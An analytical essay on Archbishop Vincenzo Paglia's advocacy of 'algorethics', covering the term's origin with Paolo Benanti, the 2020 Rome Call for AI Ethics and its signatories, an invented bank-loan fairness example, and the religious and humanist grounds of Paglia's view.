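# Vincenzo Paglia's case for algorethics, an ethics built into AI design

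## Where the word came from and how Paglia took it up

Algorethics is an ethics of algorithms that begins while engineers are still designing a system. The word joins "algorithm" to "ethics" (the Italian is *algoretica*, sometimes *algor-etica*), and the Vatican did much to spread it. One of its main advocates there was Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, president of the Pontifical Academy for Life from 2016 to 2025.

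Paglia trained in philosophy, theology and pedagogy, not computing. Born in 1945, he helped found the Community of Sant'Egidio, an association of lay Catholics, as a student in 1968. He was later a parish priest in Rome, bishop of Terni and head of the Vatican's council for the family, and Pope Francis put him in charge of the Academy in August 2016. The Academy is the Vatican's body for bioethics, the ethics of medicine and the life sciences, and it usually deals with matters such as euthanasia and the care of the dying rather than software. In *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly*, Francis (2020) connected the two by saying that biologists increasingly work with devices that depend on artificial intelligence, so the questions the Academy has always dealt with return in a new form.

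An algorithm is a procedure or set of rules for calculating something or solving a problem, according to a dictionary entry quoted in Language Log's *Algorithms*. Long division is an example. The name comes from al-Khwarizmi, a ninth-century Persian mathematician, and for centuries it referred to arithmetic; an English word-list of 1658 defines it as "the art of reckoning by Cyphers". The word's bad reputation is recent. WUGA's *How 'algorithm' got its name from a 9th-century Persian mathematician* (2026) traces it to the programs that help decide what people watch, read and listen to, and that confine them to their own tastes. Francis was thinking of weightier medical, economic and social decisions, which combine a person's judgement with an automatic calculation so that it becomes hard to work out how much each contributed.

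### A word from 2018

The word comes from Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and moral theologian who first studied engineering, taught for years at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome and advised Pope Francis on technology. *Algorethics at the UN* (2023), from the promoters of the Rome Call, the declaration on AI that Paglia's Academy launched in 2020, says that Benanti coined the term and first used it in his 2018 book *Oracoli. Tra algoretica e algocrazia* ("Oracles: between algorethics and algocracy"). This source is not independent, since Benanti is scientific director of the foundation behind the Call. In his TEDxRoma talk *Algor-Ethics* in May 2018, Benanti (2018) was already asking for a "universal language" that would make moral value intelligible to a machine. It is unclear whether the book or the talk came first.

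Neither the Rome Call's promoters nor the journalist Massimo Gaggi names anyone who used the word before Benanti. In *Non si vede ma è ovunque*, a June 2026 review of Benanti's latest book, Gaggi (2026) writes that Benanti "rebaptised" the ethics of technology as *algoretica*. That seems about right, since Benanti invented a name, and with it a programme, for a field in which other people were already working.

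Accounts that date the word to 2020 are therefore two years too late. The mistake is understandable, because on 28 February 2020, the day of the Rome Call, Paglia read aloud an address that Francis had prepared for the Academy. In it Francis spoke of "beginning to glimpse a new discipline" that "we might call" algor-ethics, as if naming it for the first time. But the same sentence refers back to his address of 14 November 2019 to a congress on the dignity of children in the digital world, where, according to the Rome Call's promoters, he first used the word.

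The word spread in 2020. The Accademia della Crusca, which watches over the Italian language, published an article by Lucia Francalanci on the passage "from algocracy to algorethics" in the new words section of its quarterly's July to September issue. The same section included pieces on *webinar* and on distance teaching, and Cialdini's *Domotizzare/domotizzazione* (2020), about a verb for automating a house.

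### If algocracy, then algorethics

Algocracy means rule by algorithms. Paglia set the two words against each other in an interview that he posted on his website on 21 February 2020, a week before the Rome Call, and that Maniscalco (2020) titled *Progress Becomes Development When It Is Governed By Ethical Choices*. Some people, Paglia said, now speak of an "algorithm-ocracy"; if there is such a thing, there must also be an "algo-ethics". (The English version has "algorithm-ethics" a few paragraphs earlier, so the term had evidently not settled in English.)

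Paglia does not mention Benanti, but the pair of terms is the subtitle of *Oracoli*, and he almost certainly found it there. Benanti's "between" presents two possible destinations. Paglia connects them with a "must", which makes them something closer to an argument. The argument fails as logic, because rule by algorithms does not by itself produce an ethics. It makes better sense as a demand, because Paglia thinks the "invasion" of algorithms is in some ways unstoppable. Refusing the technology is then not a real option, and anyone who wants to save human dignity and democracy has to work on the algorithms themselves. He compares algorithms and ethics to the warp and woof of a cloth, which are woven together from the first row, so the ethics cannot be added afterwards.

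Sometimes the danger Paglia has in mind is that machines take over decisions that people used to make. He tells Maniscalco that economic inequalities could grow worse to the extent that algorithms, not people, control economic activity. Francis later raised the case of asylum seekers. FAO's *AI Ethics* (2023) reports that in January 2023 he called it unacceptable to leave a decision on a human being's life and fate to an algorithm.

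At other times Paglia worries about the people who own the machines. He calls big data the new oil and the new gold, and fears "a sort of new slavery" built on it. With facial recognition, he says, there are no longer rich and poor, "only absolute tyrants and their powerless subjects". In an address a week later, Francis expresses the same worry more calmly, describing a select few who know everything about everyone else while nobody knows anything about them. Their concern is concentrated power, which a company could hold over its users even if its algorithm were scrupulously fair. So even a successful ethics of algorithms might not address everything Paglia calls algocracy. He seems partly aware of this, since in the same interview he also calls for international legal regulation.

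### Microsoft's request

By Paglia's own account, the Academy's work with technology companies began when Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, came to visit. Smith explained, he recalls, that Microsoft's engineers were "condemned" to bring out a new product every week and knew they could do excellent things, in medicine for instance. They wanted the Academy to accompany them in their work, not simply to organise a conference with the Vatican. Paglia briefly acknowledges that some might suspect Microsoft of wanting an endorsement. He says he accepted because he trusted Smith and because the Academy would keep complete freedom.

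He also reports that Smith had a commercial reason. Microsoft's competitors could develop facial recognition just as well, and Smith told him that unless all the companies agreed on a regulatory structure, they would all "fall into an abyss". On this account, a company that holds back alone gains little, because a rival will sell the product anyway, so it has an interest in rules that bind everyone. Paglia says the managers of Microsoft and IBM took up moral questions because they knew their businesses were at risk without clarity on them.

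Five years later he told the story again, in an interview with Vatican News during the AI summit in Paris. The outline is the same in Allaire (2025), with some details shifted. The visitor is now "the successor of Bill Gates", a loose description of Smith, and he is worried by developments both good and terrible. Out of his request, Paglia says, came the idea in 2019 of drafting a charter on the ethical, educational and legal sides of AI. (He also puts the signing in January 2020, a month too early.)

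Paglia said in 2020 that the Academy had taken up the study of AI at the request of a multinational and not on its own initiative, but the Academy's own interest also seems to have played a part. In 2018 he had made Benanti a corresponding member with a particular brief for artificial intelligence, and Allaire introduces the 2025 interview by saying that the collaboration with Smith grew out of an interest the Academy already had. In 2019 the Japanese scientist Hiroshi Ishiguro told the Academy's annual meeting that the present human condition would be the last biological one, a prospect Paglia found "chilling". Smith's visit may well explain why there was a joint declaration with companies, but it does less to explain why the Academy was thinking about AI at all.

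In 2020 Paglia explained why he favoured working with AI companies over simply publishing the Church's view of AI for them to read. He said technology was so far ahead of moral awareness that it was like a car already careering downhill, and that one had to be aboard from the start because jumping in later might be too late. He also argued that outsiders can pick up the jargon and even write rules, but will not really understand what is going on, and nobody will listen to them. In his view, research, testing, production and distribution each bring their own moral responsibilities, so a critic who considers a technology only once it is on the market has missed most of them. He even called it sinful not to get involved when one can.

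Paglia's precedent was the "Social Question" of the nineteenth century, when industry was breaking up peasant society and the Church, as he tells it, felt a duty to enter the world of work with new thinking. The comparison is loose, because the Social Question was above all about workers, whereas this time, by his own account, the invitation came from the head of a company. I think the point about knowledge is stronger than the point about influence. Someone who takes part in the discussions will understand more than someone who stays out of them, but understanding a product does not give an adviser any power to stop it.

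### The Rome Call and its later signatories

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a voluntary declaration with six principles, from transparency to security and privacy. Its first signatories were the Academy, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the Italian government's innovation ministry. They signed it in Rome on 28 February 2020, at the close of the Academy's annual assembly and during a workshop called "RenAIssance: for a Humanistic Artificial Intelligence". The president of the European Parliament attended. In an address read out by Paglia, Francis called the declaration "an important step". The declaration's page, *The call*, describes the signatories as "pointing to a new algorethics".

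In April 2021 Francis set up the RenAIssance Foundation, based at the Academy, to support ethical reflection on new technologies. Paglia became its president and Benanti its scientific director. On 10 January 2023 the foundation held its first major event, a signing at the Vatican by Jewish and Muslim leaders, organised with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the interfaith commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate. Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz and Sheikh Al Mahfoudh Bin Bayyah spoke alongside Paglia, who welcomed a "joint call for algorethics to guide the design of artificial intelligence". At the UN General Assembly that September, Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, asked for algorethics to be applied in practice.

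At the end of the January meeting, Paglia announced that leaders of Eastern religions would sign in Japan in July 2023. The signing took place a year later, on 10 July 2024, when sixteen representatives of different religions met at the Peace Memorial in Hiroshima and added their names. Paglia afterwards described the text as signed by "all the religions", which was an overstatement, though the range of signatories had grown. By February 2025 it also included the American network-equipment company Cisco, the Church of England, India's Catholic bishops and, by Paglia's count, 200 Latin American universities. He told Allaire that the Holy See promotes the Call, but that it belongs to those who sign it because they take on the responsibility.

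In the same interview he applied his argument about insiders to legislation. He said that Europe had already written shared rules for AI, but without directly involving politics and the big technology companies, and that rules written without them have little meaning and little value. In 2020 he had claimed only that the Church could not be useful from the outside. Extending that reasoning to lawmakers gives the companies much more influence. Anyone who thinks companies should not help draft the rules that govern them will disagree with him here.

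Benanti, Francis and Paglia did the most to spread the word, each in a different way. Benanti supplied the concept and kept developing it; his keynote at the 2023 signing was about translating moral values into something a machine can compute. Francis gave it authority by using it in his addresses and by creating the foundation. Paglia brought in the Academy. He gave Benanti a place there, said yes to Smith, presided over the signings, and made the public case in language a newspaper reader could follow. Little in that case is technical, and he borrowed the word itself. But a word from a friar's book title does not usually end up in a declaration signed by Microsoft and IBM, and this one did in large part because Paglia was willing to put the Academy behind the project.

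Paglia turned 80, the mandatory retirement age, on 21 April 2025, the day Francis died. On 27 May the new pope, Leo XIV, named Renzo Pegoraro to succeed Paglia at the Academy. Benanti stayed on as papal adviser on AI under Leo and has moved from the Gregorian to Luiss, a university in Rome. Paglia still advocates algorethics as of 2026.

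## What algorethics means and what ethics by design requires

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) defines algorethics in two ways in a single paragraph. The first definition is an approach of "ethics by design", which means building ethical requirements into a system from the start of its development. The second, two sentences later, is "the ethical use of AI". Designing a system and using it are different jobs, usually done by different people. A hospital can use a program recklessly even if engineers designed it well, or carefully even if they designed it badly.

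### One word, several jobs

Pope Francis gave the word at least three more meanings. In the address that Paglia read out for him in February 2020, Francis described a discipline that would aim for a "competent and shared review" of how people and machines come to work together. By January 2023, in *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis* (Francis, 2023), he was describing algorethics as "ethical reflection on the use of algorithms", which he wanted to see in technical work as well as in public debate. Unlike a review, this reflection would not require companies to open up their systems. At the G7 summit in June 2024, as Vatican News (2024) reported, he used the word for a set of "global and pluralistic" principles that cultures, religions, international organisations and large companies could all support, which sounds more like a diplomatic agreement than a branch of study.

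Paolo Benanti uses "algorethics" in the most technical sense, to mean moral values made computable. His example in the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *Father Paolo Benanti Explores Rome Call for AI Ethics* is a machine that can grant or refuse a bank loan. His version is close to what computer scientists call value alignment, the problem of making an AI system act on the right values. It is also the most exacting version, because a program can't apply a value like fairness until someone defines it as a formula, or at least as a target for training.

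Paglia mostly follows Francis. His own fullest statement of his case is his address of 28 February 2020, in which he warns of "algo-cracy" but never uses the word algorethics. A year later, in *Tecnologie digitali ed etica*, an article for an Italian education journal, Paglia (2021) adopted Francis's phrase about a new discipline, "the ethical development of algorithms", and cited Benanti's *Oracoli* in a footnote. In a speech to journalists reported by Piccione (2023) in *Vincenzo Paglia appeals to the need for an ethics of algorithms*, he called it "an ethics of algorithms", based on Catholic social teaching and offering guidance, not "containment". He quoted Francis's definition in the same speech as if the two were the same, although guidance is much softer than review. He does not take up Benanti's demand for computable values in any of these texts.

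The loose meaning of algorethics creates a practical problem, because a company could say that it practises algorethics whether its engineers rebuilt a system or its managers spent an afternoon reflecting on one.

### What the Rome Call asks for

The Call is only a few pages long. After an introduction it has three parts, on ethics, education and rights. The part on ethics starts from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and requires technology to include every human being, to serve the good of humanity and of each person, and to care for the planet. It adds that people must know when they are dealing with a machine. The part on education asks for teaching that crosses the humanities and the sciences, and for elderly people to keep access to offline services during the transition. The part on rights proposes a "duty of explanation", which would cover an algorithm's purpose as well as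 its criteria, and it encourages new regulation of riskier technologies such as facial recognition. It ends with the six principles:

1. Transparency: AI systems must, in principle, be explainable.
2. Inclusion: developers must consider everyone's needs, so that everyone can benefit.
3. Responsibility: those who design and deploy AI must proceed responsibly and transparently.
4. Impartiality: nobody should create bias or act on it.
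5. Reliability: AI systems must work reliably.
6. Security and privacy: AI systems must work securely and respect their users' privacy.

The current wording on the Rome Call for AI Ethics website is stricter in places than the 2020 original. Systems must now be "understandable to all", whereas an explanation that only engineers could follow might satisfy the original. The principle of responsibility has become accountability, so somebody must always answer for what a machine does, whereas in 2020 the signatories promised only to behave responsibly.

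Paglia explains the text's generality by pointing to human rights, which gave people with different religions and philosophies a middle level on which they could agree, short of detailed legal rules. He concedes that applying the six principles "is not automatic" and needs constant attention. Most of that work remains, because wording that the Academy, Microsoft and a government ministry can all accept will probably permit products that its signatories would disagree about.

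### Paglia's argument, step by step

The address that Paglia (2020), in *2020 General Assembly of The Pontifical Academy for Life*, gave on the day of the signing begins from a political aim. Neither governments nor private business should hold "doctrinal or authoritarian power" over the new technologies. He thinks this is possible only if ethics has a role throughout research and development, and not just when the product is "built and in the box". His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

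- Ethics that arrives after the product is finished comes too late. At that point, he says, experience shows that appealing to ethical principles is "almost useless".
- Leaving the end user to decide how to apply a device properly, with only abstract ideas of rights and dignity to go on, is not enough.
- Ethics therefore has to accompany the whole production cycle. The cycle starts with the choice of projects in which to invest and runs through research, design, production and distribution to use by individuals and organisations, with people of different skills contributing in each phase.

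In his address that day, Francis added that it is not enough to trust the moral sense of researchers and developers. Paglia did not raise this point in his own speech, but he did in his 2021 article.

"Almost useless" is too strong. Paglia gives no example of the experience he appeals to, and a footnote to his 2021 article contains evidence against the claim. There he notes that a book by Microsoft's Brad Smith praises the European Union's data protection law partly for the technological changes it led companies to make. The law changed how those companies designed their technology long after they had built their businesses. The Rome Call also asks for regulation. It seems right to say only that some choices are hard to reverse once a product is on sale. That is enough to justify starting early, but not to dismiss later efforts.

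His argument about users is stronger. Many people affected by an algorithm never use it. A loan applicant, for example, does not choose the bank's software and may not know that it exists. Paglia also worries that people who do use a device now adapt to it much more than it adapts to them, and that it feeds on their unwitting compliance. If he is right, lessons in "critical consumption" have to train a judgement that the product has already begun to shape, though he still considers such education necessary.

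He gives less of a reason in the case of developers, but one is easy to supply. Even scrupulous engineers can disagree about what is fair, and none of them has a mandate to decide for everyone else. Their employer also usually decides what the system should achieve.

The boldest part of Paglia's conclusion is that ethics should start at the investment stage, when it could still prevent a product from being made. At the design stage, it can mostly just improve the product. The Call refers to responsibilities "from design through to distribution and use" and never mentions investment, so Microsoft and IBM signed something narrower than what Paglia was arguing for in the same room.

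### Who would do the accompanying

In 2021 Paglia proposed that intermediate bodies, associations that stand between the individual and the state or company, should represent users' ethical concerns at every stage of development. He took the idea from Francis's address the year before. Trade unions and consumer associations are familiar examples of such bodies. Paglia's political aim is to keep both "political totalitarianism" and "technocratic liberalism" from directing the technology, and a body that belongs to neither the state nor the company might help.

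He does not say who would sit on these bodies, who would choose them, whether they could inspect a system or whether a company would have to listen. He writes that how to achieve all this "remains open". He goes on to praise Ingénieurs sans frontières (Engineers Without Borders), which asks in its manifesto that engineers accept responsibility for the social side of their work and that universities teach it. The idea is admirable, but a body of engineers cannot stand in for the users, and a page earlier he had called relying on engineers' moral sense insufficient.

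A committee of users for every phase of every product would also be unworkable. Daniel Innerarity, who holds a chair in AI and democracy at the European University Institute, suggests a more practical rule in the *Book of Abstracts* (2026) from a conference of SIpEIA, the Italian society for AI ethics, where Paglia also spoke. He writes that people should be present during the life cycle of AI at different moments and in different ways, depending on "what is at stake". Under that rule, a system that decides on loans or asylum would need such a committee far more than a photo filter would.

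### A loan program from investment to use

Benanti's example of a bank loan is a good way to test these ideas. Suppose a bank wants a program to decide who gets a loan, and its applicants come from two groups. I have invented the figures: 80 of 100 applicants in group A would repay, compared with 60 of 100 in group B.

At the investment stage, the bank decides whether to automate its lending, and for what kind of loan. At the research stage, it considers its data, which show whether past borrowers repaid but not whether the people it turned away would have. If the bank was once too strict with group B, it knows less about the reliable borrowers in group B than about those in group A.

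At the design stage, suppose for simplicity that the program predicts repayment perfectly. If the bank lends to everyone who would repay, it approves 80 people in A and 60 in B and makes no mistakes, but a member of B is less likely to get a loan. If the bank wants equal approval instead, it has to choose how many people to approve in each group. The table shows the results when it starts with the best prospects in each group.

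| Policy | Loans in A | Loans in B | Sound borrowers refused | Defaulters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to all who would repay | 80 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal approval at 60 | 60 | 60 | 20, all in A | 0 |
| Equal approval at 70 | 70 | 70 | 10, all in A | 10, all in B |
| Equal approval at 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 20, all in B |

If the bank approves the same number *k* from each group, with *k* between 60 and 80, it refuses 80 − *k* sound borrowers in A and accepts *k* − 60 defaulters in B. These mistakes total 20, the gap between the groups, for every *k* in that range, and more outside it. So even with a perfect predictor, the bank cannot approve equal numbers without making mistakes, and it can choose only which kind to make.

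Lending to everyone who would repay is fair in the sense that it treats people according to what they themselves will do. Equal approval at 70 turns away ten people in A who would have repaid, and they could reasonably complain that they lost their loans because of their group. It may also harm the ten defaulters in B, if they end up with debts they cannot pay. But B's lower rate may come from low wages or earlier refusals of credit, and a program that lends according to that rate will help to keep the gap open. Paglia told the Italian site OFCS in February 2020 that technology which is not at the service of humanity "doubles discrimination", and this is one way that could happen.

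The principle of impartiality does not settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about what bias is and each can say it is avoiding it. Inclusion seems to support equal approval, and reliability seems to support the predictor. The Call's list of forbidden grounds for discrimination, taken from the Universal Declaration, is not much help either. It includes "property", which, read literally, would stop a bank from considering what an applicant owns.

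Paglia's 2021 article draws a more useful distinction between undesirable differences, such as social deprivation and gaps in education, and the differences we live by, such as family, religion and work. He thinks it is a mistake to confuse them. In the loan example, we would need to ask why B repays less often. If the cause is deprivation, the gap should be repaired. If many people in B do seasonal work that they value, perhaps the bank should change its repayment dates. But the distinction does not establish that a bank, rather than a school or a government, should repair the gap.

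Sanmay Das of Virginia Tech, another speaker at the SIpEIA conference, studies how AI helps to allocate scarce resources such as housing for homeless people. He writes that aligning these systems with human preferences means some combination of fairness, efficiency and incentive compatibility (roughly, giving people no reason to game the system), depending on what "some set of stakeholders" prefers. A great deal therefore depends on who the stakeholders are. Paglia's intermediate bodies could help here in a way that the six principles cannot, because an association of borrowers could argue with the bank about the number before anyone writes it into the program. But the association would not be neutral. Borrowers would probably ask for 80 in each group, which would refuse no sound borrower and leave the bank to bear 20 defaults, at least until it raised its interest rates.

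During production, the bank should test the program separately on each group, because a real predictor makes mistakes and may make more of them about B. During distribution, a second bank might buy the program for a region where both groups repay equally often, and correcting for a gap in repayment would no longer make sense there. During use, a refused applicant needs an explanation and a person to appeal to.

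The example also shows how far Paglia is right about the problem of acting late. Years after launch, the bank can still change 70 to 75 in a minute. But it can't easily learn what it missed about the people it refused, and it would find it hard to return to deciding by hand once it has closed its branches and let its loan officers go.

### A well-designed weapon

Benanti himself sees a limit to design ethics. In his keynote at the Vatican signing in January 2023, he wanted people to also ask what a technology is for. He argued that an engineers' ethic that checks only how people make a thing and whether it meets its standards is not enough, because careful design does not make a weapon less dangerous. Transparency does not solve this either, since knowing what a car's brakes look like, or that they will stop the car in a given distance, does not tell the driver where to go.

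The loan program can illustrate his point too. If the bank used it to offer desperate people loans at ruinous interest, the program could be explainable, impartial between A and B, reliable, secure and respectful of privacy, and still do harm every time it worked. The Call also forbids using AI to exploit people, which would surely rule out this use, but that objection rests on a judgement about the loan's purpose, not the quality of the design.

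Benanti's objection is weaker against Paglia's 2020 address than against the principles alone. Someone who raises ethical questions when the bank is choosing its investments can ask whether it should offer such a loan at all. But Paglia does not say which projects should be refused or how to decide. A harmless project can also go wrong later, for instance if the bank uses a fair credit program to find people desperate enough to take the expensive loan, so the way people use a system still needs monitoring.

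### Is AI only a tool?

Paglia has seemed to give two answers to whether AI is just a tool. In 2021 he wrote that these devices are "much more than tools", because they shape the world and people's consciences, partly through language. Sky TG24's *Monsignor Paglia* (August 2026) quoted him as saying that "AI remains a tool" and that the real problem is how people use it. If that were his whole view, it would undercut his case, because ethics by design makes most sense if the design matters morally before anyone uses it.

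He is unlikely to have changed his mind, however. Six months earlier, in the abstract of his lecture for the SIpEIA conference, he had written that AI "is not only a set of powerful tools", because it changes work, care, education, politics and even how we understand the person. He added that AI is not a moral subject, because it has no conscience, experience, freedom or responsibility. In July 2026 he was still discussing algorethics, algocracy and the power of the big platforms on Radio Radicale's *Puntini sull'AI* (2026). In October he told the news agency Adnkronos, in an interview carried by Zazoom's *Ai monsignor Paglia* (2026), that ethical reflection must accompany the development of AI, repeating his 2020 position almost word for word.

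Paglia appears to call AI a tool in reply to people who think of it as a kind of person, and to tell people who think tools are neutral that this one is not. Both replies are already in the 2021 article, which describes devices that shape consciences but are also machines without bodies that imitate appearances. In the 2023 speech that Piccione reported, Paglia said that AI is unique in its ability to act on its own, and also that these are "only machines" that do not know we exist.

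Others in the same circle speak in similar terms. Francis said in 2020 that such tools are not "neutral", and at the G7 in 2024 he said that the benefits or harm of AI "will depend on its use" (National Catholic Reporter, 2024). FAO reported that Brad Smith said at the 2023 signing that "we must ensure that AI remains a tool". Smith evidently sees this as an aim, since he says it must be ensured.

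The second half of the August remark, that the *real* problem is human use, fits Paglia's argument only if "use" includes what companies do when they decide to build, train and sell a system. He may well mean this, since if machines have no responsibility, people have all of it, and the people who build the machines have a large share. But most listeners will take "use" to mean what happens after they buy the product, and Paglia said in 2020 that waiting until then to address ethics was too late.

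## The religious and humanist grounds of Paglia's view

Paglia holds people responsible for machines because of his view of human beings, which he takes from the Bible and Catholic social teaching, the Church's doctrine on society. He thinks non-believers can share much of this view. How much of algorethics they can accept depends on which parts require his faith.

### Four principles, four cases

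In the speech that Piccione reported, Paglia based algorethics on the dignity of the person, justice, subsidiarity and solidarity, a list he took from Pope Francis. The Church's official compendium of its social teaching has the common good instead of justice.

Paglia admitted that the principles achieve little in their general form. In his 2021 article, he wrote that they need an interpretation precise enough to stop a profit-centred "business ethics" from exploiting them, and sharp enough to make a difference in real situations. He then raised several cases, mostly as questions.

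Dignity is the worth that people have whether or not they are useful to anyone. Paglia asks whether patients will be able to choose a human nurse, accepting less efficiency for more humanity, or whether the health service will offer them a robot or nothing. He also asks what will protect someone who refuses a care device because it conflicts with their idea of human relationships. Offering such a choice costs money, and if a hospital charges extra for the human nurse, only richer patients will really be able to choose.

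Justice means giving people what is due to them. Paglia's example is medical diagnosis, where a biased algorithm could discriminate against some patients. To be just, a hospital would have to test the algorithm separately on each group of patients, as a bank would with a loan program.

Solidarity is a commitment to the good of everyone, including people one will never meet. Paglia applies this principle to big data. He would like ordinary people and communities to be able to use it easily, much as elderly people can now use the internet to find information and contacts. He fears that large companies, security services and political authorities will keep it to themselves.

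Subsidiarity is the principle that decisions belong with the smallest or most local body able to make them well. Paglia wants communities to have a say in the collective effects of automation, but he gives no example. Suppose a village clinic is considering a diagnostic program that misses 10% of illnesses in most patients and 15% in a minority. Among 30 sick patients from that minority, the clinic should expect four or five missed cases instead of three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among 3,000 such patients, a national body should expect 450 instead of 300, a difference too large to put down to chance. So the clinic can sensibly decide whether the program suits its patients and staff, but a larger body has to test it for bias. The condition that a body be able to decide well matters a great deal in AI, because evidence of harm is often visible only in large numbers.

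### Gift, limit and vulnerability

Paglia considers technological progress compatible with his faith. He told Maniscalco in 2020 that progress is the result of human labour, and that people can achieve it only because God gave them the intelligence and ability to be its authors and masters. On this view, an engineer has real authority over a machine, but that authority ultimately comes from God.

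Paglia takes the idea of a limit from Genesis, the first book of the Bible, in which God lets Adam and Eve eat everything in the garden except the forbidden fruit. He reads this as a lesson that human beings need to know their limits. If they forget them, he says, they become like Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods in Greek myth, and think themselves God's equals. He distinguishes caring for life from creating it, and says that "not everything that can be done must be done."

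The Genesis story gives a reason to expect a limit but does little to show where it is. God says which tree is forbidden, but engineers have no comparable instruction. By Paglia's own test, discoveries are worthy when they help people to know, to heal and to remain human, and people should be on their guard when discoveries "compromise and manipulate what is human". A pacemaker easily passes this test, but a drug that slows ageing is a harder case because it might prevent disease and also change what a human life is like. The test can also apply to software if "manipulate" covers systems that steer people's habits, which worried Paglia in 2021. But the test is hard to apply without first agreeing on what is human.

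By 2026 he was putting less weight on prohibition. In *Sento l'urgenza di un nuovo umanesimo contro Thiel e Musk*, an interview with Galeazzi for the newspaper *La Stampa* that April, he said that setting boundaries for research is not enough. He said the Creator gave humanity the responsibility to care for creation, "the biblical garden", and for the generations. People, in his view, are born to transform life and make it better for everyone, especially those who find it hardest. This is more useful to a designer than the forbidden fruit because it provides a goal for the system.

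His third theological claim concerns vulnerability. In 2021 he opposed ways of life that try to eliminate every vulnerability in pursuit of an "illusory" perfection. He suggested theology can show that limits and passivity are part of how people relate to one another, not only obstacles to remove. A baby or a frail old person depends on others, and much of what we value in families comes from that dependence.

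Paglia opposes the ambition to remove all weakness, and one can share that view while supporting nearly every particular cure. He does not tell sick people to value their illness, which would be cruel. In the same article, he lists intellectual deficits and "systemic vulnerabilities" among undesirable differences. Because he opposes a general ambition, his claim rarely settles a particular case. For instance, it would give the makers of a care robot a reason to preserve visits from family, but no reason to leave an old woman unable to get out of bed.

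### Machines without bodies

Paglia starts his argument about machines with the words people use to describe them. He thinks ethics should not carelessly borrow these words, as when people say that robots have experiences or that systems make decisions. He calls even the term "artificial intelligence" dangerously equivocal, though he accepts that it is hard to replace.

His reasons concern the body. Machines have none, he writes, and can process only abstract streams of data. Adding sensors does not change this, because a robot's algorithms still reduce some aspects of the world to numbers and leave out countless others that human senses catch. He describes human intelligence as inseparable from desire, which is rooted in the body and its experiences. He quotes the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who holds that brain and body are "in the same boat" and together make the mind possible. A machine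 may produce the same behaviour as an intelligent person, but by a very different process, and Paglia concludes that it imitates appearances. He told the journalists in 2023 that machines do not understand what they are saying to us.

The body also has religious importance for Christians, who believe that God became flesh in Jesus. In *Magnifica e ferita*, Spadaro (2026) identifies this belief as the high point of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical (a formal papal letter), which is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. Spadaro, a Jesuit, begins with Francis of Assisi, who had a manger prepared at Greccio in 1223 to see the hardships of Christ's birth "with the eyes of the body". Paglia's 2021 argument does not depend on the Incarnation, and an atheist who agreed with Damasio could accept most of it.

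A critic can grant that machines work differently from people but deny that this settles whether machines understand. Human senses also translate the world into signals and lose a great deal. The eye turns light into electrical impulses and misses the ultraviolet that bees see. If such a reduction ruled out understanding, people would not understand much either. Paglia's better reply would be that people want things and have something at stake, while machines do not. That may well be a good reason to doubt that machines feel, but it is a weaker reason to deny that they understand something like a proof in geometry, where it is hard to see what hunger or touch contributes.

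An essay in Doppiozero, an Italian cultural magazine, gives another example in its account of the scholar Claudio Paolucci's dispute with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, on whom Paglia draws for his picture of digital life. According to the essay, people watching a machine play a game judged its moves senseless, just as they see disorder wherever they fail to find their own order. They were poor judges of an unfamiliar way of playing. But a machine can play well without understanding the game, so the example is a stronger objection to calling the moves stupid than to Paglia's view.

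How well a program performs a task and whether it understands the task are separate questions. Tests can establish how well a program diagnoses an illness, and Paglia's argument is consistent with a machine that has no body doing this better than a doctor. The machine's success would not show that it knows what being ill is. It would be dangerous, though, for a company to assume that a program can't do much because it doesn't understand.

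For the most part, algorethics needs only the claim that people remain responsible, which holds whether or not machines can understand. A hospital is responsible for its doctors, who understand medicine, and it would still be responsible for a program that understood medicine too. Paglia quotes Francis's 2019 warning that hastily crediting machines with human abilities can become socially dangerous. If everyone says that "the system decided", fewer people will ask who chose the system.

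The stronger claim does matter for the choice of a human nurse and for the question of whom ethics should protect. If a robot cannot care about a patient, a patient who insists on a human nurse is asking for something the robot lacks, not merely expressing a taste. Paglia's principles are about persons, and he denies that AI has experience. If a future machine did have experiences, people would still be responsible for it, but they might also owe it something, and the four principles as he uses them do not cover that.

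### Common ground with non-believers

In 2020 Paglia used the motto of the French Revolution to make his secular case. He told Maniscalco that liberty, equality and fraternity are both secular and Gospel values, which believers and non-believers alike can understand. He said the Church should act as a "sentinel" over the collection of data, so that liberty is assured, equality grows and fraternity remains a goal. Paglia sensibly calls fraternity a goal rather than something to be assured, since a law can protect people's freedom from surveillance but can hardly order them to treat one another as brothers.

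The Church was slow to accept this common ground. Pope Pius VI condemned the French Revolution's declaration of rights in 1791. Paglia himself narrows the common ground by saying that Europe has a humanist heritage that the Far East and the New World lack. If he is right, it is harder to explain why people everywhere should recognise the values he draws from that heritage. The religious leaders who later signed the Rome Call in Hiroshima are evidence for his broader view that these values are shared.

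Human rights offer a broader basis, and the Rome Call starts from the Universal Declaration, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. In 2020 Paglia himself cited agreements on nuclear weapons and the Paris climate accord as precedents, and he hoped that fear of destruction might again awaken a shared morality. The Declaration is a closer parallel in one respect, because its drafters also had to find words that people with incompatible beliefs could accept. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in UNESCO's discussions, reported that ideological opponents could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked for their reasons.

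The parallel has limits. The Declaration followed a catastrophe that everyone had seen, whereas the Rome Call is meant to prevent harms that many of its signatories have an interest in playing down. Governments adopted the Declaration and later wrote binding treaties based on it, which Microsoft and a group of religious leaders cannot do.

Paglia conceded in 2021 that rights are "not independent" of founding assumptions about the human being, though he thought different worldviews could still converge on the same rights. Whether he is right depends on the case. In the case of the biased diagnostic program, one person may condemn it because they believe God loves everyone equally, and another because they believe pain is equally bad whoever feels it, but both can write the same rule for the hospital.

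An enthusiast could appeal to the right to life to defend a treatment that might extend life indefinitely. Paglia could oppose it by appealing to dignity, which for him includes coming to terms with human limits. Both would be using the language of rights, but they would reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about what a human life is. A similar disagreement arose in 1948, when Saudi Arabia abstained on the Declaration partly because of its clause on the freedom to change religion.

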